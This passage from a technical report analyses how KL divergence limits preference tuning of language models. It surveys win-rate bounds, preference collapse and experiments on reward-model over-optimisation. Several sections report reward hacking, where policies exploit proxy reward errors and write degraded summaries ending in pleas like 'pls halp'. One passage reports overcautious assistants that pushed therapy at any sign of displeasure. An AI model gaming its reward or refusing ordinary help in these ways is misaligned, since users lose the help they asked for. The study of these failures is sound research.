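So far everyone has agreed on the ranking. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, allow for disagreement. They consider a model fine-tuned on the preferred response from each pair, where both responses come from the starting model. If training succeeds perfectly, its win rate against the starting model is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

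where *q* is the probability that people prefer a given response to a random one from the starting model. They average the variance over prompts. If everyone agrees on the ranking, *q* is simply the percentile, whose variance is 1/12, and the formula gives the 67% of best-of-2. If people are indifferent between all the responses, the variance is zero and so is the gain.

Between these extremes, disagreement lowers the gain quickly. Suppose that 73% of people prefer the higher-ranked response in every pair. If one randomly chosen person picks from each pair, the resulting policy wins only 53.5% of comparisons, at a KL of 0.04 nats. Both figures are low because a single judgement carries little information about the ranking. Selecting by the majority's ranking instead raises the win rate of best-of-2 to 58%, at the full 0.19 nats. The win rate approaches 73% as n grows, but no policy can exceed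 that because 27% of people disagree with the ranking in every comparison. A win rate well below the theoretical maximum for its KL may therefore reflect disagreement among people.

The reward model may also rank responses wrongly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures this error as the share of pairs, drawn from the reference model, on which the reward model disagrees with the true ranking. Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so it can also make these errors up to n times as common. If the reward model misjudges 1% of such pairs, the true win rate of best-of-4 can be up to 4 points below the predicted one. For best-of-64 the gap can be up to 64 points, so a predicted win rate of 98% guarantees a true win rate of only about 34%.

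That worst case assumes the errors are concentrated among the responses that the reward model scores highest. Still, real error rates are well above 1%. The reward models that Zhang and Ranganath trained agreed with their judge on 83% of pairs in one dataset and 81% in another, and with errors that common, nothing is guaranteed even at n = 4. Staying close to the reference model helps, because a policy that never makes a response much more likely cannot make the errors much more common.

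Sriraman and Block propose a variant that keeps this protection however many responses one draws. It picks at random from the top 1/M of the candidates, so no response becomes more than about M times as likely. However, it needs a higher KL to reach the same win rate. With M = 8 and many candidates, it wins 93.8% of comparisons by the reward model's ranking at a KL of log 8, or 2.08 nats, while best-of-16 wins 94.1% at 1.84 nats.

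### Small wins and large wins

A high win rate can consist almost entirely of slight improvements. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and people rank correct answers above wrong ones and rank the wrong ones by how well they are written. Best-of-64 wins 98% of comparisons with the reference model but gives the correct answer only 6% of the time, so nearly all its wins come from choosing a better-written wrong answer.

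Researchers disagree about how serious this objection is. Sriraman and Block argue that when people only compare pairs of responses, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists, so the win rate is the more natural measure. Zhang and Ranganath go further and prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both people's choices and how often each response occurs. But their proof allows any increasing function of the preference probability, including some that give decisive preferences extra weight. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale. Correct answers and serious harms seem to be such cases, and for them a high win rate at a small KL is weak evidence that tuning achieved what people most wanted.

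For rewards that do have a scale, Mroueh derives a corresponding limit. If the reward model's scores for the reference model's responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

$$\text{gain in expected reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

At 0.19 nats the gain is at most 0.62 standard deviations, and at 1.84 nats it is at most 1.92. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this limit. When the scores are exactly normal, the ideal policy of the penalised objective reaches the limit, and best-of-n falls slightly short, with gains of 0.56 standard deviations at n = 2 and 1.77 at n = 16. Heavier tails allow larger gains because the reference model then occasionally produces responses far better than its average.

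Because the maximum gain grows with the square root of the KL, the first fraction of a nat can add the most reward. The first 0.5 nats can add one standard deviation, and adding a second takes another 1.5 nats. These figures are for the score that training optimises. Mroueh also shows that if the reward model increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from the base model, the limit on the gain in true reward falls below the square-root curve.

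### What a training run achieves

All these results give the largest preference gain possible at a given KL, but a policy with the same KL can also make responses worse. Keeping the worst of 16 responses has the same KL as keeping the best, 1.84 nats, but wins only 6% of comparisons.

Actual training also falls short of the theory, as Zhang and Ranganath found with Pythia-2.8b. They trained a judge model on human preference data, relabelled the data with its preferences and used the same judge to measure win rates, so training and evaluation relied on the same preferences. They ran 72 configurations of reinforcement learning on two datasets, with β from 0.001 to 1. The best configuration won about 70% of comparisons with the starting model, and many won fewer than half. Standard RLHF won between 55% and 70% on one dataset and between 58% and 67% on the other, well below what the theory predicted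 for its ideal policy.

Replacing the reward model's scores with the judge's own preferences made RLHF worse, so the reward model's errors were not the main cause. The training loss predicted the win rate reliably, but β and the choice of objective did not, so Zhang and Ranganath blamed the difficulty of optimisation. A run that fails in this way may end with a small or a large KL.

Gui and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they trained models to imitate best-of-8. Fine-tuning on the winning responses alone should ideally reproduce best-of-8, but the resulting model was only marginally better than the reference model. Adding a loss that also used the worst of the eight responses brought the model much closer to best-of-n in both win rate and KL. The study is small, but it shows that a trained policy can win most comparisons at a small KL without selecting from several samples. How close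 a model comes to best-of-n depends heavily on the training method, and reinforcement learning usually needs a larger KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

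## Theory: how much KL a given preference requires

The KL that a preference requires depends on how often the reference model already responds the way people want. Raising a behaviour to 90% of responses takes at least 0.37 nats if the reference model shows it half the time, and at least 12.1 nats if it shows it once in a million responses.

### The least KL for a given change

Take any behaviour, such as asking a clarifying question. Suppose the reference model shows it with probability *p* and the tuned model with probability *q*. The KL over whole responses then splits exactly into four terms:

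$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,K_{\text{with}} + (1-q)\,K_{\text{without}}$$

K_with is the KL between the two models' distributions over responses that show the behaviour, and K_without is the KL between their distributions over all other responses. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms are the least KL that can move the behaviour's probability from *p* to *q*. A policy reaches this minimum by making every response with the behaviour *q*/*p* times as likely and every other response (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) times as likely. Going from 50% to 90% makes clarifying questions 1.8 times as likely and everything else a fifth as likely, which gives a KL of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats.

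| Frequency under the reference model | Least KL to reach 90% (nats) | Highest frequency at 0.1 nats | Highest frequency at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 72% | 100% |
| 10% | 1.76 | 26% | 69% |
| 1% | 3.8 | 8% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 5.9 | 3.7% | 22% |
| One in a million | 12.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% |

For rare behaviours, each tenfold drop in the starting frequency adds about 2.1 nats to the KL required. Over a 200-token response, 12.1 nats is only 0.06 nats per token. These limits are much tighter than Pinsker's inequality when the behaviour is rare. With a KL of 0.1 nats, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% can rise to at most 3.7%, while Pinsker's inequality would allow a rise of 22 percentage points.

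People often want several changes at once. If the behaviours are independent in the reference model, their minimum KLs add up, so raising ten behaviours from 10% to 90% takes at least 17.6 nats. Correlated behaviours can require less. If the reference model's well-organised answers also tend to be polite, making well-organised answers more common also makes polite ones somewhat more common, at no extra KL.

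The KL coefficient β determines how strongly people must prefer a behaviour before RLHF makes it common. If all responses with the behaviour get one reward and all others get another, the optimal policy raises the behaviour's log odds by the reward gap divided by β. Going from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the log odds, and going from one in a million to 90% adds 16. With β = 0.1, these changes require reward gaps of 0.22 and 1.6, which under the Bradley–Terry model mean that 55% and 83% of people prefer the behaviour. With β = 1, the first change requires 90% of people to prefer it and the second requires all but one in nine million, so a large β can keep a rare behaviour rare even when almost everyone prefers it.

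### Removing a behaviour and introducing one

Setting *q* to 0 or 1 gives the cost of removing a behaviour completely or making it universal:

$$\text{never: } -\ln(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{always: } -\ln p$$

We can think of both policies as drawing from the reference model until a response qualifies. The KL is the natural logarithm of the average number of draws this takes. If 1% of the reference model's responses contain an insult, getting a response without one takes 1.01 draws on average, so removing insults requires a KL of 0.01 nats. If 1% contain a useful warning, getting a response with one takes 100 draws on average, so always including the warning requires a KL of 4.6 nats. If each starts at 0.1% instead, the required KLs are 0.001 and 6.9 nats.

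Removing a habit requires a large KL divergence only when nearly every response has the habit. Eliminating an opening phrase that appears in 99% of responses requires 4.6 nats, because the tuned model must always do something that the reference model did once in 100 responses. The KL required therefore depends on how rare the replacement is in the reference model's responses. Suppose a reference model answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, vaguely 89.9% of the time and correctly 0.1% of the time. Removing the wrong answer requires 0.11 nats if people are content with vague ones, but always giving the correct answer requires 6.9 nats.

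People often want fine-tuning to stop a model from doing something it did only occasionally. Fine-tuning can fully satisfy such a preference with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the base model.

### When a small KL proves that a preference was not learned

The minimum-KL formula can also prove that tuning failed. If people want a behaviour in at least a share *q* of responses, and the measured KL is below the minimum for going from *p* to *q*, the tuned model cannot have reached that share. Suppose people want clarifying questions in response to ambiguous requests, and the reference model asks one in 0.1% of cases. If the KL on those prompts is 1 nat, the tuned model asks one at most 22% of the time, so it still doesn't ask in most cases. If the reference model already asked half the time, the same KL would be compatible with always asking.

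As with Pinsker's inequality, the proof requires the KL of whole responses, and averaging over unrelated prompts weakens it. If 2% of the prompts are ambiguous and the average KL over all prompts is 0.05 nats, the KL on the ambiguous ones could be as high as 2.5 nats, which is enough to raise the rate of clarifying questions from 0.1% to about 46%. Within the ambiguous prompts, developers can use the average rate even if it varies from prompt to prompt, because the formula is convex, so uneven changes only raise the KL.

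Developers need only an upper bound on *p* to calculate a minimum KL. If 10,000 responses from the reference model contain no clarifying question, developers can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 0.03%. Raising the frequency to 90% would then require a KL divergence of at least 7.0 nats.

Such a proof shows that the behaviour stayed uncommon, but not why. β may have been too large, or the training data may never have included the behaviour. If the reference model produces a response once in a million attempts, a dataset of 100,000 pairs drawn from it has only an 18% chance of containing that response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that to reach the ideal policy, existing methods need preference data covering the whole space of prompts and responses, which is extremely hard to collect because there are so many possible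 responses. They recommend gathering new comparisons during training, using a second policy to explore responses that differ from the main policy's. Lowering β without data on the missing response would not help, because the reward model would have no evidence that people like it.

### Matching a split in opinion

When people disagree, a developer may want the model's responses to split in the same proportions as people's opinions, which can require very little KL. If 70% of people favour A and the reference model already gives A 70% of the time, the required KL is zero.

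RLHF usually misses this match because of the algorithmic bias that Xiao and colleagues identified: at β = 1, it multiplies the reference model's odds by the odds among people. If people favour A by 70 to 30 and the reference model gives A 10% of the time, the tuned model's odds are

$$\frac{10}{90} \times \frac{70}{30} = 0.26$$

so it gives A about 21% of the time. The table applies the same rule to other reference models, with the 70 to 30 split unchanged.

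| Reference model gives A | Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | Tuned model gives A, β = 0.1 | Least KL to match opinion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% | 1.03 |
| 50% | 70% | over 99.9% | 0.08 |
| 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | 0 |
| 90% | 95% | over 99.9% | 0.15 |

At β = 1, the KL in the first row is only 0.05 nats, while matching opinion would require 1.03, so a small KL does go with a failure to capture opinion. In the third row, the reference model matched opinion before tuning. RLHF moves it away and raises the KL from 0 to 0.06 nats, so a lower KL would have meant a better fit there.

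No single β solves the problem, so a developer would need a different one for every prompt. Setting β = 0.28 brings the first row to exactly 70% but raises the second to 95%.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a minority opinion virtually disappears from the tuned model's output. A small β can cause it, as the β = 0.1 column shows. So can a lopsided reference model, and the opinion that disappears may then be the majority's. Suppose the reference model gives A 99% of the time but only 30% of people favour A. At β = 1, the tuned model still gives A 98% of the time, at a KL of 0.006 nats. Stopping training early does not fix this, because the target itself is wrong. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the bias remains if KL is replaced with another f-divergence, the family of measures to which KL belongs.

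### A remedy for preference collapse and its limits

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make the ideal policy match opinion exactly. They required the best policy to give each response a probability proportional to *e* raised to its reward, and solved for the penalty. Apart from terms that don't affect the result, the only solution is to reward the policy for variety:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

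The added term averages to the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The reference model no longer appears in the objective, so its biases cannot affect the target.

Removing the reference model can make the text unreadable, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model has not learned to give all of them very low scores. When the team trained OPT-1.3B with this objective, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, and lower values usually mean more natural text. One response from the Llama-2-7B version was the word "thank" repeated over and over.

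Their practical version brings the reference model back as a filter. It applies the entropy term to responses whose reference probability is at least a threshold α, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. In theory, the ideal policy still matches opinion among the responses above the threshold. The results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 were as follows, with the mismatch measured against the reward model's preferences:

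| Method | Mismatch | KL from reference | Perplexity | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 0.01 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Remedy, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.03 | 5.08 | 227 |
| Remedy, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 0.07 | 5.64 | 254 |
| Remedy, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.22 | 10.73 | 256 |

Ordinary RLHF had the smallest KL and the worst match, which supports the view that a small KL is a bad sign, but the largest KL did not give the best match. The paper defines KL over whole responses, but the values it reports are probably per token, because it also reports an entropy of only about 1 nat for responses of more than 100 tokens. If so, the totals per response range from about 1 nat to more than 50.

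The comparison has other weaknesses. The remedy more than doubled the length of responses, and length strongly affects the probabilities used to calculate the mismatch. Although the remedy is meant to encourage variety, its responses had lower entropy than those of ordinary RLHF. The theorem covers only whole responses, but in practice the threshold presumably applies to single tokens, because a 200-token response almost never has a probability as high as 0.1. Xiao and colleagues describe their way of identifying natural text as somewhat arbitrary, and they limit the goal to prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion.

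Another obstacle is that pairwise comparisons do not reveal how many people favour each response most, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while a second population divides equally among all six possible rankings. Every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50 in both populations, but B is the favourite of nobody in the first and of a third of people in the second. No method based only on the comparisons can match these shares in both populations, whatever KL it uses.

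Kim and colleagues propose a method that guarantees each group some representation in exchange for a lower win rate. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured representation by dividing the probability that a policy recommends each film by the share of people who rank it first, then taking the lowest ratio. Without a KL penalty, RLHF won 78% of comparisons with a random choice of film but scored zero on representation. Their method won 60% and scored 0.49. When they tuned a small language model on a simulated population's favourite colours, DPO won 86% of comparisons with the starting model, while their method won 62% but again had better representation. The trade-off was much weaker on ordinary instructions, where the two methods' win rates differed by about a percentage point.

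### Average satisfaction under a KL limit

Developers may care less about matching the split in opinion than about how satisfied people are on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far preference tuning can fall short of the best possible average when people disagree. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. People choose between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utilities multiplied by a constant that sets how reliably they pick the one with higher utility. When the constant is 1, a person picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 only 73% of the time. When it is 10, they almost always do.

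Gölz and colleagues write this constant as β and the KL coefficient as λ. This report writes the constant as *s* to distinguish it from the KL coefficient. Notation varies widely in this literature. Xiong and colleagues write the KL coefficient as η, Kim and colleagues use β for a setting that trades representation against win rate, and the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses β in the KL-penalised objective but calls it "tilt strength (inverse temperature)".

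The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy within a given KL limit could reach to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility available within that limit. Results for a KL limit also apply to the usual KL penalty, because no policy with equal or lower KL scores higher on the same reward than the ideal penalised policy.

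Some distortion is unavoidable, because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. Suppose a small minority loves response A and has no use for anything else, while the majority slightly prefers every other response to A. For the right size of minority, each comparison splits 50 to 50, so the data give no hint that A has the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

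$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

This bound is 1.08 at *s* = 1, 2.5 at *s* = 5 and 5.0 at *s* = 10. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it at any KL limit by looking for a policy that no other policy within the limit can beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF does worse. Its distortion grows at most with the square of *s* without a KL limit, but can grow exponentially with one.

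Their proof for RLHF uses three responses, A, B and C. To illustrate it with *s* = 10, suppose one person in 5,000 gives B a utility of 1 and the others 0, while everyone else gives C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.1 and B a utility of 0. On average, A is 500 times as good as B. Both nearly always lose to C, but the few people who love B reliably choose it over C, so B beats C in 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons and A beats C in only 2.2. If C appears in the preference data 50,000 times as often as A or B, nearly all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C, and the reward model scores B above A.

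Now suppose that the reference model gives A and B about half the time each and C hardly ever, and that the KL limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This limit is just enough, by the minimum-KL formula, to make either A or B nearly certain, but far too little to make C common. RLHF puts nearly all the probability on B, although A would have satisfied people far more at the same KL.

The example requires an extreme reference model. Because the reward model scores C far above the other two, RLHF uses the available KL to make C more likely unless the reference model gives C almost no probability. With these numbers, even a hundredfold loss requires that probability to be below about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, although C dominates the preference data. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on the preference data differing greatly from the reference model, and they leave open how RLHF performs when the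 two match.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, takes up that case by analysing RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the scores within a fixed range. In a representative case, the distortion grows in proportion to *s* × *B*, apart from logarithmic factors. *B* is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the preference data and its probability under the reference model. When the two distributions match, the distortion is proportional to *s*, as it is for Nash learning, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. According to the paper's lay summary, the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

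Given the reply, the exponential loss seems to come from unsuitable data, not from the KL limit alone. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the reference model's responses. If they use comparisons of other models' responses, *B* may be large even when the models seem similar, because differences in token probabilities multiply over a long response.

Distortion also compares only policies within the same KL limit, so even a perfect score does not mean people got what they wanted most. In the three-response example, nearly everyone gives C a utility of 1, but the best policy within 0.69 nats almost always produces A, which has a utility of 0.1. Raising the probability of C from 10⁻¹⁹⁰ to 0.9 would take more than 390 nats.

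## Experiments that track preference as KL grows

In experiments, people's preference for the tuned model first rises with the KL divergence and then falls, as the model begins to exploit errors in the reward model. A small KL can therefore mean that training stopped before preference peaked, but a larger KL can give worse responses. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2022, so their models are several generations old.

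### Human judges of summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They used RLHF with a penalty on KL divergence from an SFT model trained on the posters' own summaries.

Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of these comparisons, while an SFT model ten times its size won 43%. Length explains part of the gain, since correcting for it lowered the win rate of the larger 6.7-billion-parameter policy by about 5 points, to about 65%. With β = 0.05, the smaller policy ended 18 nats from its reference model and the larger one 14 nats. For a 48-token summary, 18 nats is about 0.4 nats per token.

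The team also tested how hard they could optimise an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model by training policies against it at different values of β. Light optimisation made labellers like the summaries more, but with heavier optimisation their preferences fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

The paper lists three policies trained against this reward model, with KLs of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats at β = 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL fivefold, which is close to the fourfold increase expected in theory if the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution. In that case, the ideal policy's KL is proportional to 1/β².

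The sweep also included a policy with a KL of 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, this is about 5 nats per token, so the policy makes a typical token around 180 times as likely as the reference model does. One of its summaries, for a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of different posts repeat the misspelling "postponees", the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea such as "pls halp". The very large KL had ruined the writing, but as Stiennon and colleagues point out, the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

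The closing pleas probably result from an error in the reward model. The team took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. This kind of error matters little while such endings are uncommon, but training makes them more common because they score well.

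Reward models were also less accurate on the tuned model's summaries. The larger one agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model but only 62% of pairs from the tuned model. Some of this drop reflects harder comparisons, because labellers also agreed with one another less often (60% of the time, down from 71%). When labellers compared two of the tuned model's summaries, they chose the one that was more likely under the SFT model only 47% of the time, so a summary's closeness to the reference model did not indicate its quality.

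The KL at which preference starts to fall depends on what training optimises. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to select summaries either by their reward models or by ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE.

### Reward and the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. For much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL from the initial policy. The KL was usually below 100 nats and the penalty coefficient β was only 0.001, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than about 0.1. The team thought the penalty might have been unnecessary.

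They explain the pattern by considering a small change to the policy. Suppose tuning multiplies each response's probability by 1 + ε*h*(*y*), where *h* averages zero over the reference model's responses and ε is small. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h), \qquad \text{gain in reward} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, r)$$

The KL depends on the square of the change, while the reward depends on the change itself. Eliminating ε gives

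$$\text{gain in reward} \approx \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reference model's scores and ρ is the correlation between *h* and the reward. When ρ = 1, this is the limit that Mroueh later proved for scores without heavy tails. Bai and colleagues had guessed in 2022 that their line might be an upper limit on reward. A policy that also changes things unrelated to the reward has a lower ρ, and at ρ = 0.5 it needs four times as much KL for the same gain.

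Bai and colleagues also ask whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only makes it favour some of its existing behaviours. They call the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined, but suggest that the straight part of the curve might reflect only a change in which behaviours the model favours. If so, a policy could gain a lot of reward without learning new skills, and a small KL would not mean that it had learned nothing useful.

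The straight line is weak evidence for this. A KL of tens of nats is not a small change to whole responses, although it may be the sum of many small changes to individual tokens. If the reference model's scores are normally distributed, the ideal policy follows the same line at any KL, even when it makes a one-in-a-million response the usual one, which few people would describe as something the reference model already did.

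The scores on this line came from a reward model, so the team checked how closely a second reward model's scores would match. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies on one model's scores and evaluated them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the model used for training giving the higher scores. The scores diverged less when the reward models were larger. The check can miss errors that both reward models share, and they probably share some because both halves came from the same data collection.

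An earlier stage of the same project shows that the same KL can be too large for one preference and too small for another. Many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Stopping training earlier would have reduced the excessive caution but would also have left the models less helpful.

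### A simulated judge

Measuring the whole rise and fall with human judges takes a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose score, the gold reward, stood for true preference. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

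The gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves well, with *d* standing for the square root of the KL:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

*R* is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues write them as α and β, but their β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning fails near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

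Setting the derivative to zero gives the KL at which the gold reward peaks:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; \mathrm{KL} = \left(\frac{a}{2b}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; \mathrm{KL} = e^{2(a/b - 1)}$$

Under reinforcement learning, *a* was about the same for every proxy, while *b* fell steadily as the proxies grew. The peak's KL depends exponentially on *a*/*b*, so a larger proxy can move the peak to a much higher KL. For illustration, the peak would be at 7.4 nats if *a*/*b* were 2 and at 55 nats if it were 3. No single KL can therefore serve as a general threshold for over-optimisation.

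The formulas also give the share of the best possible gain that a policy has reached at any fraction of the peak KL, and this share doesn't depend on *a* or *b*.

| KL as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

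Under reinforcement learning, a policy that stops at a quarter of the KL at which the gain peaks already has 85% of the maximum gain. If training continues past the peak, the gain falls to zero at 7.4 times that KL. A policy with a small KL compared with other runs may therefore have little to gain from further training on the same reward model.

#### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. For each point of proxy reward that a policy gains, the expected gain in true reward is then

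$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy reward and never falls.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. The team had seen this happen in other experiments, where policies gave very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

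In one example from Gao and colleagues, the question is what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 selects "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selects an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selects an answer about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The KLs are about 1.4, 3.6 and 9.3 nats, so the only correct answer came from the policy closest to the reference model. They warn that individual questions don't follow the average curve closely.

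The example also shows a weakness of the method, because the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge. The experiments measure how closely a policy follows the gold model's preferences, which may differ from people's. The proxies and the gold model had the same architecture and may share errors, so a real reward model could fail sooner than these proxies did. The team saw curves that looked similar in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, but called for tests in other settings.

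#### The size of the policy and fresh feedback

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 6-billion-parameter policy. This policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. A small gain can therefore mean that the starting model was already good. They tested only two policy sizes.

The KL at which preference peaks may also depend on how often developers collect new feedback. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models roughly every week on comparisons of the latest policies' responses, which improved crowdworkers' ratings. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of *b d* log *k* if a policy covers the same total distance in *k* equal steps, with a new reward model for each. At the KL where preference would peak with a single reward model, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of one. This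 assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances *d* add up, neither of which they tested. But if the prediction is even roughly right, policies at the same KL can differ greatly in how well they fit human preferences, depending on the feedback used to train their reward models.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n

In both OpenAI studies, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality when the average reward was the same. Their best-of-512 policy had a KL from the SFT model of 5.2 nats, while the policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model at β = 0.05 had a KL of 19.0.

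Gao and colleagues explain the difference by how each method searches. Best-of-n chooses among the initial policy's own responses, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step, building on the previous step. When these changes push in a consistent direction, *d* grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL grows with the square of that number. The team saw roughly this growth when training without a penalty.

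Another possible reason is a difference in ρ, the correlation in the square-root formula. Best-of-n changes a response's probability only according to its score, so ρ stays high. A training step changes parameters that affect many responses, and it can shift wording or format without affecting the score. These shifts lower ρ and raise the KL without adding reward.

For this reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised a policy. Some changes raise the KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. The proxy score was a better basis for comparison, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning had more similar gold rewards at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning's gold reward was lower at first and later peaked higher.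 A KL of 4 nats may therefore be well past the peak for best-of-n but near the start of the curve for reinforcement learning.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their experiments, but varied it in a separate set of runs with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Policies that reached the same KL had the same gold reward, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty made the KL level off sooner, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early.

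The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but the gold reward did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two widened. Someone who saw only the proxy reward and the KL would have thought the penalty made training more efficient. A policy with a small KL may have been stopped well before the peak by a large β, in which case it has missed some of the available gain and lowering β should help. But if the policy is already at the peak, lowering β makes it worse. We can't tell which case applies from the KL alone, but we can by using a judge who did not supply the training data.

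Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already keeps each new policy close to a recent one. This slowed the growth of the KL from the initial policy even without an explicit penalty, and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can reach a high proxy reward at a small KL with no gain in true reward, so this combination doesn't show that the policy has learned preferences efficiently. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. The result depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme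 values falls more slowly than any exponential.

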